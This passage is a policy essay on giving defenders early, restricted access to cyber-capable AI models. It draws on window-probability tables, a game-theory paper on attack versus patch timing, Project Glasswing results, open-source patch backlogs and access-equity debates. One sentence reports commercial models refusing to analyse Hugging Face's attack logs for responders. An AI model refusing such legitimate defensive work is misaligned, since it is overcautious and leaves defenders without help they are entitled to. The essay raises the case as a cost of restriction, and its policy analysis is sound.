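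| Window | Defenders need six months on average (m = 2) | Defenders need three months on average (m = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 35% | 57% |
| 6 months | 52% | 74% |
| 1 year | 64% | 80% |
| No limit | 68% | 81% |

Extending the delay beyond a year adds very little. Defenders who work twice as fast do better with six months than slower defenders do with unlimited time. A developer that has already promised a year would usually gain more by helping its chosen defenders install their fixes than by promising another year.

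A fast adversary can make the window almost useless. At s = 4 and m = 0.5, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer window rarely does better.

The formula describes one typical defender and leaves out faulty repairs, leaks from the chosen group, and everyone who wasn't chosen. If the defenders in the 64% example ran a quarter of the systems at risk and protected only their own, about 16% of all systems at risk would be safe in time. Repairing widely used software can protect many more people, provided they install the update.

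### A game about the release date

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a paper for that October's GameSec conference, is more favourable to early access. In its Stackelberg game, the laboratory chooses how long defenders have the new model to themselves, then defender and attacker race to deal with the same flaws.

The attacker has to find a flaw and write an attack, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it, which takes another nine weeks in the model. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it to find the flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) mentions a Google finding that at least one real operation now turns new patches into working attacks without human help.

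Landolt and colleagues estimate each side's weekly chance of completing each step with several AI models. Adding up the average wait for each step gives these times for a single flaw:

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Attack ready | Patch shipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
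| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

When both sides use Mythos Preview, the attack is ready about three weeks before the patch. Better models speed up both sides, but the attacker has fewer steps, and the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview speeds up those steps more than the defender's. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the patch ships more than a week before the attack is ready. Withholding the model from everyone doesn't give defenders this lead, because both sides then stay with the older model.

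For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window with two flaws is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks, so the model supports having a window more strongly than it supports any particular length.

Giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80 to 95% of the random variations that Landolt and colleagues tested. These variations reflect only the differences among the five AI-generated expert personas used to estimate the weekly chances, so the result may be less robust than it sounds. They also had no public data on what delay costs a laboratory, so they tried a range of values.

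The biggest difference from *Who Does Withholding Delay?* is the assumption that the attacker has no other way to get an equivalent model during the window. At a substitution rate of 0.95 a year, the attacker would have a 35% chance of getting one within 24 weeks. The window is also about as long as open-weight models' recent lag on cyber tasks, so an attacker who could wait for an open-weight model might catch up before the window closed.

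### What early access achieved in 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, twelve major technology companies took part at the start. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations, and in June it announced about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

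OpenAI runs a less exclusive programme than Anthropic, which chose a small group. OpenAI gives qualifying defenders different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work (Ee and Kraprayoon, *Beyond Glasswing*, 2026), and argues for admitting more defenders under graduated safeguards.

Some Glasswing partners used the time well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The two versions contained different code, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase. Within a month, the partners together had found over 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, although Anthropic didn't say how many they had fixed.

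Results for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, are easier to follow because Anthropic publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the reports and patches for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
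| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number without one grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Over those 164 days, Anthropic's total rose by about 21 reports a day, while maintainers released about three patches a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived.

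In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. The rest will probably take longer on average, because the programme was only weeks old and slower patches hadn't had time to appear. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. That implies a patching rate of at most 1.1 a year. Using that rate in the formula lowers the chance of finishing first within a year from 64% to 47%, before counting the time users take to install the patches.

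These calculations may be too harsh, because Anthropic may not know about every patch and some reports don't need one. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that flaws count as real even if the maintainer has decided not to fix them, and that the company removed many duplicates from its November totals.

VulnCheck's findings are bleaker. It finds 217 fixes marked in the detailed public ledger, only 15 more than in September. It also reports that a scanner Anthropic launched in October leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the scanner's first 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

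Anthropic says that people, not the model, now limit progress. Some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly because they need time to write patches. Unless these maintainers get more staff, a longer delay may only add to their backlog of reports.

Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says the difference is largely because a company can change its own software without waiting for a volunteer. The comparison suggests that many defenders could have achieved a lot without the restricted model.

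Installing the patches also takes time. By November, Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday reports that Microsoft attributes the volume to AI-assisted searching, but not to any one early-access programme. Every organisation that runs the software, including those too small to have a security team, has to test and install these fixes.

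### Who is left out, and who decides

Small defenders have the strongest complaint about managed access. Hospitals, water companies and port authorities may be easier targets than a large software company, yet they are less likely to get early access. Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access but acknowledge that it separates AI "haves and have-nots" and that the first Glasswing group was mostly big American firms.

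One reply is that small organisations benefit when suppliers repair the software those organisations use. A hospital can install a safer browser without having access to Mythos Preview. But this does little for software that only the hospital uses, or for old equipment that nobody maintains.

Access alone wouldn't solve the problem either. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that a hospital also needs money, trained staff and a tool it can add without disrupting patient care. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending over $40 million on tools to find and repair flaws in hospital systems. This kind of help raises m in the formula, whereas a longer ban on public release raises only t.

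Restriction can also hurt defenders who have access, as when commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs in July. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests an emergency mode for responders whose identity the provider has checked, with isolated workspaces and a review afterwards. The provider would need to prevent attackers from using a stolen login to get the same privileges.

A more general objection is that controlled access lets a private company decide who may use a powerful tool. The company can refuse a competitor, withdraw access suddenly or read its customers' requests, and a government could press it to do any of these. As the assumed harm from such failures rises from the lowest quarter of the paper's range to the highest, the share of cases in which controlled access is best falls from 26% to 13%.

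The company also profits from restriction. Offering a model only through its own service protects subscription income and keeps customers dependent, whether or not this makes anyone safer. Publishing weights can also serve a company's interests, by undercutting a competitor or attracting users while other people bear the harm from misuse. Landolt and colleagues add that a laboratory that loses money by waiting may not wait long enough. A company's commercial interest can therefore favour either restriction or release, so its preference is poor evidence of what is best for everyone else.

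Outsiders need better information to judge between these explanations. Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. Publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic has a good reason to keep them secret. It has since published a coded fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report, so others can later check that it didn't change the record. The fingerprints can show that a report existed on a certain date, but not that a flaw was serious or that restricting the model kept anyone from exploiting it.

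A developer could answer some of these objections by tying the window to results. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes milestones such as tested patches, help for organisations that couldn't otherwise install them, and protected systems. The developer would state in advance what would make it reconsider the restriction, such as a comparable foreign model or its chosen defenders failing to deliver the promised repairs. If those defenders missed their milestones, the developer would have to give them more help, give others access or end the restriction.
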